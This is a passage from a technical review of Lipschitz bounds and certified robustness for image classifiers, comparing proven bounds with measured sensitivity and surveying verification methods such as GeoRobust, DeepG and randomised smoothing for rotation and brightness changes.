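The bounds aren't quite comparable, because the √n bounds hold for every set of tokens in the ball, whereas the new one holds at a single input. A certificate needs a limit on the slope at every image within its radius, so adapting the new bound would mean bounding the attention weights over that whole region, which would make it larger. In the worst case, the new bound can also grow in proportion to n instead of √n. Yudin and colleagues use it mainly for a training penalty called JaSMin, which doesn't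 require a certificate.

### The constant of softmax

Many papers on robustness take the Lipschitz constant of softmax to be 1. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that it is exactly 1/2 in every ℓp norm. Softmax changes fastest when two scores are nearly tied and all the others are far lower. For ten scores, two at 0 and eight at −20, a small step in the steepest direction changed the output by 0.49999995 times the size of the step.

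Yudin and colleagues had also derived the limit of 1/2, but Nair objects that they didn't show it was tight. Their example used weights of exactly 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which softmax can't produce because it never outputs a zero. In Euclidean distance with three or more entries, the slope gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 without reaching it.

Using 1/2 instead of 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax halves any term in a bound that contains that constant. It also means that a classifier's probabilities move at most half as far as its logits. Dot-product attention still has no finite Lipschitz constant on unrestricted inputs, because it multiplies tokens by each other before and after softmax.

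### A finite constant can be worthless

Castin and colleagues also discuss a bound that doesn't depend on the number of tokens at all:

L ≤ ‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²)

With the same illustrative values as before, the bound is about 10⁶⁷⁰ for one attention head. This proves that a finite Lipschitz constant exists, but the bound is too large to be useful.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that restricting a transformer to bounded inputs is not a significant limitation, since in practice it receives only finitely many different inputs. Image classifiers also receive finitely many different inputs when image files store each value at one of 256 levels. But every function on a finite set of inputs is Lipschitz, even one that outputs only the class label and so jumps from one class to another.

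Two different image files are at least 1/255 apart in pixel distance. If we write each predicted label as a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere, two different labels are √2 apart. The Lipschitz constant of any classifier is then at most √2 · 255, or about 361. A correct answer has a margin of 1, which gives a certified radius of 1 / (√2 · 361), or about 0.002. That is half a brightness step in one colour value of one pixel. No other file lies that close, so the certificate guarantees only that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same file.

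For real images, then, the obstacle is rarely whether a finite constant exists, but how large it is.

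## How far is the assumed bound from the measured sensitivity?

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the simplest proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 10⁴⁰ times the largest slope found on 200,000 images. The true constant lies between the two. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) point out in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* that many results on how well networks generalise assume a bounded Lipschitz constant without investigating what controls it in practice.

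### Measuring slopes

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to divide the distance between the outputs for two pictures by the distance between the pictures, and repeat this for many pairs. This averages the slope over the line between the pictures, so it can miss a short steep stretch. If the output rises by 1 over a distance of 0.01 and stays constant for the remaining 49.99, the measured slope is 0.02, but the steepest slope is 100.

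The Jacobian norm avoids this problem because it is the steepest slope at a single picture. For ImageNet, the Jacobian J has about 150 million entries, and researchers usually find its norm by power iteration. They start with a random direction v in pixel space and repeat two steps:

u = Jv / ‖Jv‖, then v = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

Each round turns v further towards the direction that J stretches most, so ‖Jv‖ approaches the norm. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025), the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest singular values. If σ₂ is 90% of σ₁, 50 rounds cut the error to about half a percent of its starting value. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early slightly underestimates it.

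Khromov and Singh compared the two methods on a small fully connected network, in which every value in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. After 50,000 epochs of training, the steepest image pair had a slope of 8.8, and the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) found a far larger difference in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, which measured the output of AlexNet's last convolution. The largest slope over a million random pairs of ImageNet images was 0.0073, but the largest Jacobian norm at 500 images was 1.44, about 200 times as high. When they moved an image in its steepest direction, the slope reached its full value only for very small steps.

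### Extrapolating from samples

CLEVER, a method from 2018, estimates how steep a network gets within a small ball around one picture. It draws batches of random points from the ball, at each point computes the gradient of the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's, and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This is one of the three families of distributions that maxima can follow under extreme value theory, and it has an upper end point, which CLEVER uses as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the logit gap by this estimate gives an estimated safe radius. Luo describes the method as scalable and often tight, but without a formal certificate.

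Flat gradients can make CLEVER overestimate the safe radius. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels before the network receives the picture. At almost every point, a tiny change then leaves the rounded picture unchanged, so practically every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore estimates a slope of zero and an infinite safe radius, although rounding hardly changes which pictures the network gets wrong.

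A network without rounding can cause the same error. Suppose the logit gap falls from 4 to −4 within a distance of 0.0001 and stays constant elsewhere. The slope of the drop is 80,000, but if 1,000 points are sampled at random from a line of length 2, the chance that any of them lands on the drop is about 5%. In the other 95% of such samples, the slope is zero at every point, so a fitted curve has nothing to extrapolate from.

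### Proving a bound

The way to prove a bound with the least computation is to multiply the norms of the layers. This needs one power iteration per layer and no images, so it works for a ResNet-50. It doesn't account for how the layers interact, though LipSDP, a 2019 method, partly does.

A network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the difference. Each of its two linear layers has a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, but the slope of |x| never exceeds 1. To prove the smaller figure, let x change by d, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the two ReLU outputs. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so a lies between 0 and d, and b lies between 0 and −d. This means that a(d − a) and b(−d − b) can't be negative. Now

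d² − (a + b)² = 2·a(d − a) + 2·b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)²

No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most |d|, and 1 is a valid bound.

LipSDP automates the search for such identities. It gives each neuron a multiplier (both are 2 in the example) and looks for the multipliers that prove the smallest bound. The multipliers must make all eigenvalues of one large matrix positive, so the search is a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

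The matrix has one row for every input value and every hidden neuron, which limits how large the network can be. For ResNet-50, the input and the first convolution alone would need 953,344 rows and about 900 billion entries, although most would be zero. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) say in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that the computation such methods need grows exponentially with depth. Khromov and Singh decided against tighter bounds because the computation would have restricted them to handwritten digits or at most CIFAR-10. Integer programming can give exact constants for ReLU networks, but it needs even more computation, and the version Luo reviews measures distance by the sum of the changes or by the largest single change, not by Euclidean length.

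Local bound propagation limits the proof to a ball around one picture. It works forward through the network, calculating the range of values that each neuron's input can take within the ball. ReLU has a slope of 1 if the range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. If the range includes zero, the proof has to allow for both slopes. Fast-Lip, an early method of this kind, bounds each entry of the gradient separately and combines the worst cases, even when no single picture could produce them all.

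### Why products are loose

One layer can undo another's stretching, as in the earlier two-layer example, and the resulting error in the product compounds with depth. Take the matrices

A = diag(10, 0.1) and B = diag(0.1, 10)

The matrices A and B each have a norm of 10, but BA is the identity. A network built from 25 such pairs returns its input unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, even though the product of its 50 matrix norms is 10⁵⁰.

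Trained layers don't cancel this neatly, but smaller gaps between each layer's norm and its actual stretching still multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers stretches the relevant directions 6.3 times less than its norm allows, the product of the norms is 10⁴⁰ times too large. Zou and colleagues give two reasons to expect such gaps. The direction that one layer stretches most may not be among those the previous layer can produce, and ReLU and max pooling tend to bring two inputs closer together.

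SeqLip, a refinement of the product bound, corrects for the first of these by measuring how well the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up. For very wide layers with independent random directions, Luo finds that this lowers the bound by a factor of about π per pair of neighbouring layers. In a plain 50-layer network, that would remove about 24 orders of magnitude. The directions in trained layers aren't independent, so the real correction could be quite different.

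ReLU can also have a large effect. When Zou and colleagues removed it from trained networks, the steepest slope between image pairs rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 for AlexNet and from 0.048 to 1,100 for GoogLeNet. Both networks had been trained with ReLU, so the increases measure how strongly ReLU reduces the differences in each network, not how a purely linear network would behave after training.

### The gap grows with depth

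| Network | Layers | Steepest image pair | Largest Jacobian norm found | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | 3 | – | 135.8 | 389.1 |
| AlexNet, convolutions | 5 | 0.0073 | 1.44 | 2,510 |
| GoogLeNet, convolutions | 21 | 0.048 | – | 9.67 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | – | measured on 200,000 pictures | about 10⁴⁰ times the measured norm |

The AlexNet and GoogLeNet slopes, from Zou and colleagues, are for features rather than logits and use pixel values from 0 to 255, so they can't be compared directly with the other rows. The ratio of bound to measurement is comparable across rows, and is about 3 for the toy network and 1,700 for AlexNet.

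In the toy case, Khromov and Singh could check which figure was closer to the true value. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to sort points in a plane into three classes. The 45 training points came from three overlapping clusters, and the network learned to classify them all correctly. Its largest Jacobian norm at a training point was 135.8. A search over a million points in the surrounding square found a maximum of 144.2, which is 6% higher, and searching a square with four times the area gave the same maximum. The product bound, 389.1, was 2.7 times that maximum. The network's output changed most steeply along the boundaries between classes, close to the training points, which explains why those points gave a good estimate.

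A search like this works in two dimensions, where a million points can be spaced 0.01 apart. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and trying just two settings for each would mean testing 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pictures.

Khromov and Singh trained three ResNet-50 networks and computed their Jacobian norms on 200,000 training images. The product bound was around 10²⁷ before training, and by the end of training it exceeded the largest measured norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. They used a Lipschitz constant of 1 for max pooling, although ResNet-50's overlapping windows make it 2. Correcting this would double the bound, which is negligible compared with the gap.

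The bound also tracked changes during training poorly. According to the fitted trends, it grew about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the largest measured slope grew by about 22%. A loose bound can do better when comparing networks of the same type. Gamba and colleagues trained CNNs of increasing width on small images and found that the product bound and the average measured slope rose and fell together. Both peaked near the width at which the network became able to fit all its training images. The average slope of vision transformers peaked in the same way.

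### Looking for steeper inputs

The maximum measured for an ImageNet network could still be far below the true maximum, so Khromov and Singh looked for inputs with higher Jacobian norms. For a ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 training pictures with the highest norms and averaged them in pairs. The averaged pictures had higher norms than ordinary pictures, but by less than a factor of two. In CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the pictures with adversarial versions changed the largest norm by between −6% and +4%.

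They conclude that the measured maximum is a much better guide than the product bound to the "effective" Lipschitz constant, which covers realistic pictures and inputs close to them. That seems right for the kinds of input they tried, but none of these searches directly targeted steep slopes. The mixtures were simple averages, and the attacks targeted inputs with a high training loss, where the slope may not be greatest.

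The maximum was also still rising as the number of pictures grew. For the ResNet-18, it averaged 220 on random subsets of 50,000 pictures and 249 on subsets of 200,000, and the reported error figures imply about 279 for the full training set.

The true Lipschitz constant can't be lower than the measured slope of 279. Even if it were exactly 279, a picture with a margin of 4 would have a certified radius of only 4 / (1.414 × 279), or 0.010. If the inputs were normalised first, as they were for the ResNet-50, the radius is about 0.002 in pixel distance, roughly sixty times smaller than the common radius of 36/255. So a better method of proving global bounds couldn't give such a picture a useful certificate on this network, and a local bound or a different network would be needed.

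### Measured slopes only for the vision transformer

Khromov and Singh also measured a small vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, using a single training run. They give no upper bound for it because self-attention alone has no finite Lipschitz constant. Layer normalisation makes the whole network's constant finite, but a proved bound would probably be as uninformative as ResNet-50's. With the earlier illustrative matrices, the bound for a single attention head was about 37,000. Multiplying that bound across twelve blocks gives about 10⁵⁵, before counting the other heads, the shortcuts, the per-token networks or the normalisation.

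The vision transformer therefore has no measured gap, and its slopes alone can't show whether it is more robust than the ResNet-50. That comparison also requires each network's margins, because the scale of the logits is arbitrary.

### How much of the gap local bounds close

Xu and Sivaranjani aim to combine the accuracy of LipSDP with information about a particular region. Their method splits the large matrix condition into a series of small problems, one per layer, and passes a summary matrix from each layer to the next, so the computation grows in proportion to depth. At each layer, the method also calculates the range of each neuron's input within the region and uses it to narrow the possible slopes of the neuron's activation function. If every slope in a layer is fixed, the layer is linear throughout the region, and the method merges it with the next one before taking a norm. This recovers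 the cancellation that the product bound misses in the example with A and B.

In experiments, the local bounds were significantly tighter than global ones. As the region around a point shrank, they approached the exact Jacobian norm at that point, so in a small enough region the proven bound can be very close to the measured sensitivity.

These experiments used fully connected networks much smaller than a ResNet-50 or a ViT. One set had 5 inputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, and another used networks trained on handwritten digits. The size of the region matters as much as the size of the network, because a wider ball leaves more neurons undecided and moves the local bound back towards the global one. A ball wide enough to include a brightness offset of 0.1 can also contain pictures of other objects. A bound that closely matches the measured sensitivity near a single picture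 therefore helps little with lighting, unless the proof covers only the brightened versions of that picture and not the whole ball.

### The worst direction and ordinary changes

A Lipschitz constant describes a classifier's sensitivity in the most damaging direction, and a change in lighting or camera angle is unlikely to move an image in that direction. None of the studies discussed here compares the slope of the classifier's output along a lighting change or rotation with the Jacobian norm on the same images, so the most relevant ratio is missing.

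For noise, arithmetic gives a range. If the noise is weak enough for the network to respond almost linearly, the root-mean-square slope in a random direction is

‖J‖_F / √150,528

where ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the Jacobian. Because the Jacobian has 1,000 rows, ‖J‖_F is at least ‖J‖ and at most √1,000 · ‖J‖. The typical slope for random noise is therefore between 1/388 and about 1/12 of the slope in the worst direction. Where a network falls in this range depends on whether it is sensitive to one direction or to many.

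Zou and colleagues took 50 pictures and found the shortest step in the steepest direction that changed AlexNet's label, typically around 4 in pixel distance. They also moved each picture in 1,000 random directions, most of which were worse at changing the label than the steepest direction. A brightness offset of 0.1 is about ten times as long as the typical step in the steepest direction, yet the networks in the software brightness tests kept most of their accuracy. This comparison is rough because those tests used different networks.

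If the ResNet-18's logits kept changing at a rate of 279 along a brightness offset of 0.1, they would move by about 48,000 after input normalisation, far beyond any values such a network normally produces. The average slope over the offset must therefore be much lower. This could be because the logits are not very sensitive to brightness or because steep slopes never extend far, but we can't tell which from the final change in the logits.

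Adversarial changes come close to the worst case. In the CIFAR-10 CNNs that Khromov and Singh tested, the steepest slope under attack was 80% to 83% of the largest Jacobian norm. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) partly measured the effect of milder changes in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. They altered CIFAR-10 pictures with a mix of flips, shifted crops, shape changes and erased patches, then divided the change in the logits by the pixel distance. After 16 epochs of training, the median slope was 0.24, the 99th percentile was 0.69 and the maximum was 3.05. These figures combine several kinds of change, and there is no Jacobian norm for the same network to compare them with.

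The missing measurement would be easy to make. For lighting, it requires a picture's logits before and after a slight brightening, the pixel distance between the two versions, and the Jacobian norm at the original. For rotation, the Lie derivative already gives the rate of change per degree, and dividing it by the distance the picture moves per degree would give the sensitivity. The published values use softmax probabilities, so someone would have to repeat the calculation with logits.

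### Confidence doesn't imply local stability

A confident prediction might seem to make a steep slope nearby less likely. Asante and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. Take a picture x₀, a direction u of length 1 and a classifier with two logits:

f₁(z) = A − n · ⟨z − x₀, u⟩ and f₂(z) = 0

The term in angle brackets is how far z lies from x₀ in the direction u. At x₀ the margin is A and the training loss is log(1 + e^(−A)), so a large enough A makes the classifier as confident as we like. The slope is n everywhere, and n can be any number. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the probability of the correct class at x₀ is 99.995%, but a step of just over 0.01 in the direction u changes the predicted class.

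The proof shows that a classifier's slope can't be inferred from its margin or loss at a single point. It uses a classifier built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like it. Margins still matter, because a certified radius depends on the margin divided by the slope. Asante and colleagues apply this result to adversarial training, selecting pictures by how much the logits change under augmentation. On CIFAR-10, attacking only the 20% of pictures with the highest scores in each batch gave 38.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 31.9% when they selected by margin. That supports using their score to choose training pictures, but the score doesn't prove stability.

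Like confidence, slopes measured at test pictures can't prove that a network's Lipschitz constant is small. For any finite set of test pictures, a few extra ReLU neurons could add a narrow spike to the network's output somewhere between them. This could make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large without changing the output or Jacobian norm at any test picture. Ordinary training may never produce such a spike, but no number of low measurements can rule one out.

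## Can a Lipschitz assumption support a guarantee against rotation or lighting?

A Lipschitz constant can support a guarantee against rotation if it is proved and small enough. Researchers have proved such a constant for the formula that rotates the pixels and used it to certify small CNNs. For networks the size of ResNet-50, the fastest tools estimate a Lipschitz constant from their own tests, so their results are strong evidence but not proofs. Uniform brightness and contrast changes to a stored image are easier to certify, because a program can test every distinct result.

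### Testing some angles and covering the rest

The basic method tests some angles and uses a limit on how fast the classifier's margin can change to cover the angles in between. Suppose the margin is 0.5 at every tested angle and changes by at most K = 0.8 per degree. The margin can't reach zero within 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 degrees of a tested angle, so tests just under 1.25 degrees apart cover every angle between them. Seventeen tests are then enough to certify a picture for every angle from −10 to 10 degrees.

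Here K limits how fast the margin can change per degree of rotation, so it depends on the network as well as the image. One valid choice is √2 · L times the distance the image moves in pixel space per degree. If L is the product of ResNet-50's layer constants, K exceeds 10⁴⁰. The tested angles would then have to be less than 10⁻⁴⁰ degrees apart, which makes the method useless.

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of tests. Suppose the picture can also shift in two directions and change size, and each of these changes can lower the margin as much as rotation can. Each of the four parameters can then use up only a quarter of the margin, so it needs about 64 values instead of 16. Testing every combination takes 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) tests per picture.

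Estimating K from the tests themselves can give a value that is too low, as CLEVER's estimates can be. Suppose the margin is 0.5 everywhere except in a dip 0.2 degrees wide around 3.1 degrees, where it falls to −0.5 and recovers. The slope there is 10 per degree. Tests at 2.5 and 3.75 degrees both give 0.5, so the measured slope is zero and the image appears safe between them.

### How GeoRobust searches

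GeoRobust, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to compare 18 ImageNet networks, doesn't need to know K in advance. It adapts DIRECT, an optimisation algorithm from 1993, and works as follows:

1. It rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1, which turns the possible settings into a box with the unaltered picture at its centre.
2. It divides the box into thirds along each parameter and computes the margin at the new centres. For rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, the first three tests are at −13.3, 0 and 13.3 degrees.
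3. It chooses which boxes to divide next. A large box may qualify because it leaves room for a deep drop between tests, and a small one because the margin at its centre is already low.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a limit on tests, rounds or box size.

Wang and colleagues loosened the rule in step 3 so that GeoRobust divides more boxes per round, because a graphics processor can classify many altered pictures at once.

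Without those limits, the search would eventually divide every box and get as close as desired to the lowest margin. Wang and colleagues also prove how fast this happens. With n parameters and T rounds,

lowest margin found − true lowest margin < K̃ · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

where K̃ is the margin's Lipschitz constant on the rescaled box. For four parameters and 150 rounds, the limit in their ImageNet tests, the right-hand side is 0.29 · K̃. If K̃ were 10, the true minimum could be up to 2.9 below the lowest margin found, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 could take 100 million rounds. The theorem gives no number at all until someone supplies K̃, and GeoRobust has no proven value for it.

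### Why "verified" is conditional

GeoRobust labels a picture "verified" if the following estimate is above zero:

estimated minimum = lowest margin found − K̂ · r

K̂ is the steepest slope between neighbouring tests so far, and r is half the sum of the side lengths of the box with the lowest margin. The estimate is a valid lower bound if the true minimum lies in that box and the slope inside it never exceeds K̂. Wang and colleagues state the first condition. The second condition fails for a narrow dip.

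The first condition can fail even if K̂ is correct. Suppose the lowest margin found is 0.5, in a box 0.16 degrees wide, and K̂ is 0.8 per degree. The estimated minimum is 0.5 − 0.8 · 0.08 = 0.44, so the picture counts as verified. But another box might be 4.4 degrees wide with a margin of 1 at its centre. Based on that one test, the margin could fall to 1 − 0.8 · 2.2 = −0.76 at the edge of the box. A sound method would have to rule this out before certifying the picture.

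GeoRobust also measures slopes by changing one parameter at a time, which can miss the effect of changing several together. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) shows that the kinks in bilinear interpolation add terms such as |a + b| to the margin, where a might be a rotation and b a shift. For example, a margin of 1 + |a + b| − |a| − |b| stays at 1 when only a or only b changes, but drops to −1 at a = 1 and b = −1. Later rounds of GeoRobust test combined changes and may find such a drop, but the slopes measured from the first centre don't show it.

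The effect is modest in practice. Bounja and Sakat predicted whether each of 16,384 combined changes would alter a ConvNeXt's answer. Adding up the separate effects was wrong 12.0% of the time, and including the joint terms reduced that to 10.2%.

### How well the search works

The evidence for GeoRobust is good when only one parameter varies. Wang and colleagues tested rotation and scaling on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In all five tests, the verified accuracy equalled the accuracy found by a grid search of 2,000 settings, although GeoRobust needed to try only 244 settings per picture on average. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the grid points are 0.03 degrees apart, so any dip that the grid missed must be very narrow.

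They also compared GeoRobust with the ResNet-50 grid search described earlier, which started from a clean accuracy of 74%:

| Changes allowed | GeoRobust accuracy (%) | Grid accuracy (%) | GeoRobust tests | Grid tests | GeoRobust seconds | Grid seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58 | 58 | 667 | 2,000 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Shift | 57 | 59 | 1,046 | 5,000 | 3.6 | 11.9 |
| Rotation and shift | 46 | 49 | 1,187 | 10,000 | 4.1 | 29.3 |
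| Rotation, shift and scaling | 46 | 46 | 1,295 | 100,000 | 4.5 | 251.3 |

Where GeoRobust's figure is lower, it may have found errors that the grid missed, or it may have failed to verify some pictures. The agreement in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Spread evenly over four parameters, 100,000 tests cover about 18 values of each, or one angle every 2.4 degrees, so both searches could easily miss the same narrow dip.

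GeoRobust left many pictures undecided in the 18-network comparison. With ResNet-50, it found no error for 54% of pictures but verified only 31%. With ResNet-101, it found no error for 54% and verified 48%. The gap may be larger for ResNet-50 partly because its search used about 800 tests per picture instead of the usual 1,300, but Swin had a similar gap (35% and 13%) with the usual number of tests.

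*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) describes a newer method with the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its search could in theory settle on a local minimum and wrongly report that a network is robust. The method runs a single curve through the space of settings, which reduces a search over several parameters to a search over one, and estimates the Hölder constant along the curve as it goes. It works on ImageNet networks and large video classifiers.

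### Proving the slope of the pixels

A sound alternative is to use a Lipschitz constant only where someone can prove a small one. The formula for rotating a picture is known, so a program can calculate limits on how fast each pixel value can change with the angle. A second program, called a verifier, then checks the network on every image within those limits.

DeepG, from 2019, works this way. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain what it does for each pixel:

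1. It rotates the picture to several angles and fits a straight line that stays below the pixel's value at all of them.
2. It proves a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the pixel's value can change.
3. It divides the range of angles into short pieces, computes the gap at each midpoint and subtracts the limit times half the length of the piece. If the lowest result is negative, the line has to move down by that amount.

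A second line bounds the value from above in the same way. This is the covering argument again, but with a constant small enough to be practical. In one MNIST test, the constant for the steepest pixel was 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree. Dividing a one-degree range into about 250 pieces is then enough to place the line to within 0.001.

The guarantee is sound but conservative, because the limits also allow images whose pixels are rotated by different angles. Splitting the range of angles into narrower intervals helps. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, Cohen and colleagues certified 86 of 100 images using six-degree intervals and 98 using one-degree intervals. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's slow optimisation steps with formulas that run on a graphics processor, which cut the time per image in the one-degree test from 211 seconds to 0.4.

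Batten and colleagues instead tightened the limits by using two line segments above and two below each pixel's curve. For a small CNN on MNIST and rotations of up to 10 degrees, this raised the share of certified pictures from 20% to 48% without splitting the range, and took about 17 minutes per picture. For a six-layer fully connected network and rotations of up to 15 degrees, they certified 2% of pictures, found an error for 32% and left 66% undecided.

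A moving camera also changes the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the approach to cameras viewing flat scenes such as road signs and runways. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of test pictures against camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of one degree. For networks that read traffic signs, they certified none against rotations of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to a metre. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the network fails, and the verifier ran out of time in 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases.

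### Smoothing over the parameter

Randomised smoothing avoids the need for a Lipschitz constant of the original network. *TSS* adapts it to image transformations by taking the vote over random settings of the transformation instead of noisy copies. The vote shares change gradually with the setting, however abruptly the network's own answer changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard formula for the certified radius:

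r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the standard deviation of the random changes, p₁ is a lower limit on the leading class's share of the vote, and p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The formula is for noise added to pixel values, but it also works for a brightness offset, because two offsets add up as long as the values aren't clipped or rounded in between. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.05 · (2.33 + 2.33), or 0.23. The vote therefore stays the same when the picture is brightened or darkened by up to 0.23. An offset of 0.23 moves the picture a pixel distance of 90, but the certificate covers only brighter and darker versions of the same picture, not every image within that distance.

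Two digital rotations don't combine exactly into one, because each interpolates the picture again. According to Wang and colleagues, *TSS* takes 17.7 seconds to analyse an MNIST picture and 1,201 seconds for an ImageNet picture when the change has one parameter. GSmooth, a related method from 2022, trains a second network to imitate the transformation.

Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, because a finite number of random draws leaves a small chance that the limits on the vote shares are wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so a company that certifies the vote but deploys the original network to save computation has no guarantee.

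The following results for rotation use all three approaches:

| Method | Pictures and network | Range | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified or "verified" (%) | Seconds per picture | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | CIFAR-10, 5-layer CNN | ±10° | 74 | 65 | 2,390 | proof |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10, 5-layer CNN | ±10° | 74 | 65 | 1.9 | proof |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet, 7-layer CNN | ±5° | 59 | 18 | 3.7 | proof |
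| GSmooth | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | – | 65.6 | – | statistics |
| TSS | CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | ±10° | 83.2 | 70.6 | – | statistics |
| GeoRobust | CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | ±10° | 84.0 | 74.8 | 0.7 | estimated slope |

GeoRobust scores higher than the others but makes a weaker claim, so its score doesn't show that it is the better certifier. Proofs also become much harder to obtain as images and networks grow. Super-DeepG's certified accuracy is 9 points below its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41 points below on TinyImageNet, even though the TinyImageNet test covers half the range of angles.

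### Brightness and contrast

Brightness and contrast are simpler than rotation because they change each pixel value x to a·x + b, with the same a and b for every pixel. Before clipping, a straight line describes this change exactly, so there is no error to correct. Batten and colleagues' method covers both, but they report experiments only for geometric changes.

The hard part is accounting for all pixels sharing the same a and b as the changes pass through the network. Semantify-NN, a tool from 2020, adds the parameters of a colour shift or rotation to the network as inputs. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) reports that the resulting bounds are often too loose to be informative.

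For stored images, a program can test every possible result instead of relying on bounds. With 256 brightness levels, all offsets between −0.1 and 0.1 produce 51 different images. Contrast factors from 0.9 to 1.1 produce more, because each level rounds differently. Level v takes about 0.2 · v new values over that range, which adds up to at most about 6,500 images across all levels. At the speed of the ResNet-50 grid search, testing them takes about 15 seconds per picture. The method works equally well for vision transformers, whatever their Lipschitz constant.

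Rotation also produces finitely many images if the software rounds the result, but far more of them. If each of the 150,528 values changes ten times per degree, one degree of rotation produces about 1.5 million images, which would take about an hour to test.

Exhaustive testing proves robustness only to changes made by software, and accuracy fell much more in the camera experiments than in the digital ones. None of the certificates described here cover real changes in lighting.

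### Does a certificate mean the system is secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. A wrong answer can have a certificate, even when an attacker caused the error by altering the picture. If a classifier gave every input the same label, every input would get a certificate. Rotation can cause this problem without an attacker. If a photograph arrives tilted by 12 degrees and the network mislabels it, a certificate for 5 degrees either way guarantees the wrong label from 7 to 17 degrees.

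They also note that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search. They worry more about how people react to the word "guarantee", because a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a limited certificate is better than none, but think that false confidence is likely to turn certificates into "security theatre". Their argument is strongest for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can switch to a change that the certificate leaves out. It is weaker for accidental changes, such as rotation from a loose camera mount. If the mount can't turn by more than 5 degrees, a certificate for 5 degrees rules out one cause of error on the pictures it covers. The objection about wrong answers also matters less for certified accuracy on labelled test pictures, which counts only correct answers.

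Even poor certification results can help a developer decide which image changes to add to the training data. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, the share of pictures certified against shearing fell from 76% to 4% when the allowed strength doubled from 0.1 to 0.2.

### What a safety argument has to disclose

Anyone who uses such a result in a safety argument should state:

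- **The set covered.** This includes the range of each parameter, which changes may occur together, and how the software interpolates and fills empty corners. For camera turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of pictures with black filling and 42% with mirrored filling. With smoothing, the statement should also give the confidence level and say that it covers the vote.
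- **The source of K.** It may come from the transformation's formula, from the network's weights or from the same tests that it is supposed to extend.
- **Whether anyone proved K.** A sound formula isn't enough if the program computes it wrongly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier certifiers were exploitably unsound in some circumstances. One reason for caution is that many use power iteration, which can underestimate a layer's norm. Durand and colleagues also had to add parameter values that the earlier code of Batten and colleagues had left out when looking for the steepest slope.

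Super-DeepG proves that 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures keep their correct label at every digital rotation from −10 to 10 degrees, using a K calculated from the rotation formula. GeoRobust's search found no error on 74.8% of the test pictures. None exists on those pictures, provided the worst angle lies in the box the search identified and the slope there never exceeds the steepest one it measured.

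## Which changes to data, architecture and camera settings reduce the sensitivity?

The largest measured gain comes from changing the camera settings. When software chose the exposure that suited a ResNet-50, the network's accuracy on photographs of a screen rose from 32% to 79%, with no change to its weights. Changing the architecture can completely remove sensitivity to 90-degree rotations. Training on altered images is the simplest method, but it mostly helps with alterations like those in the training set and often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

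### Training on altered pictures

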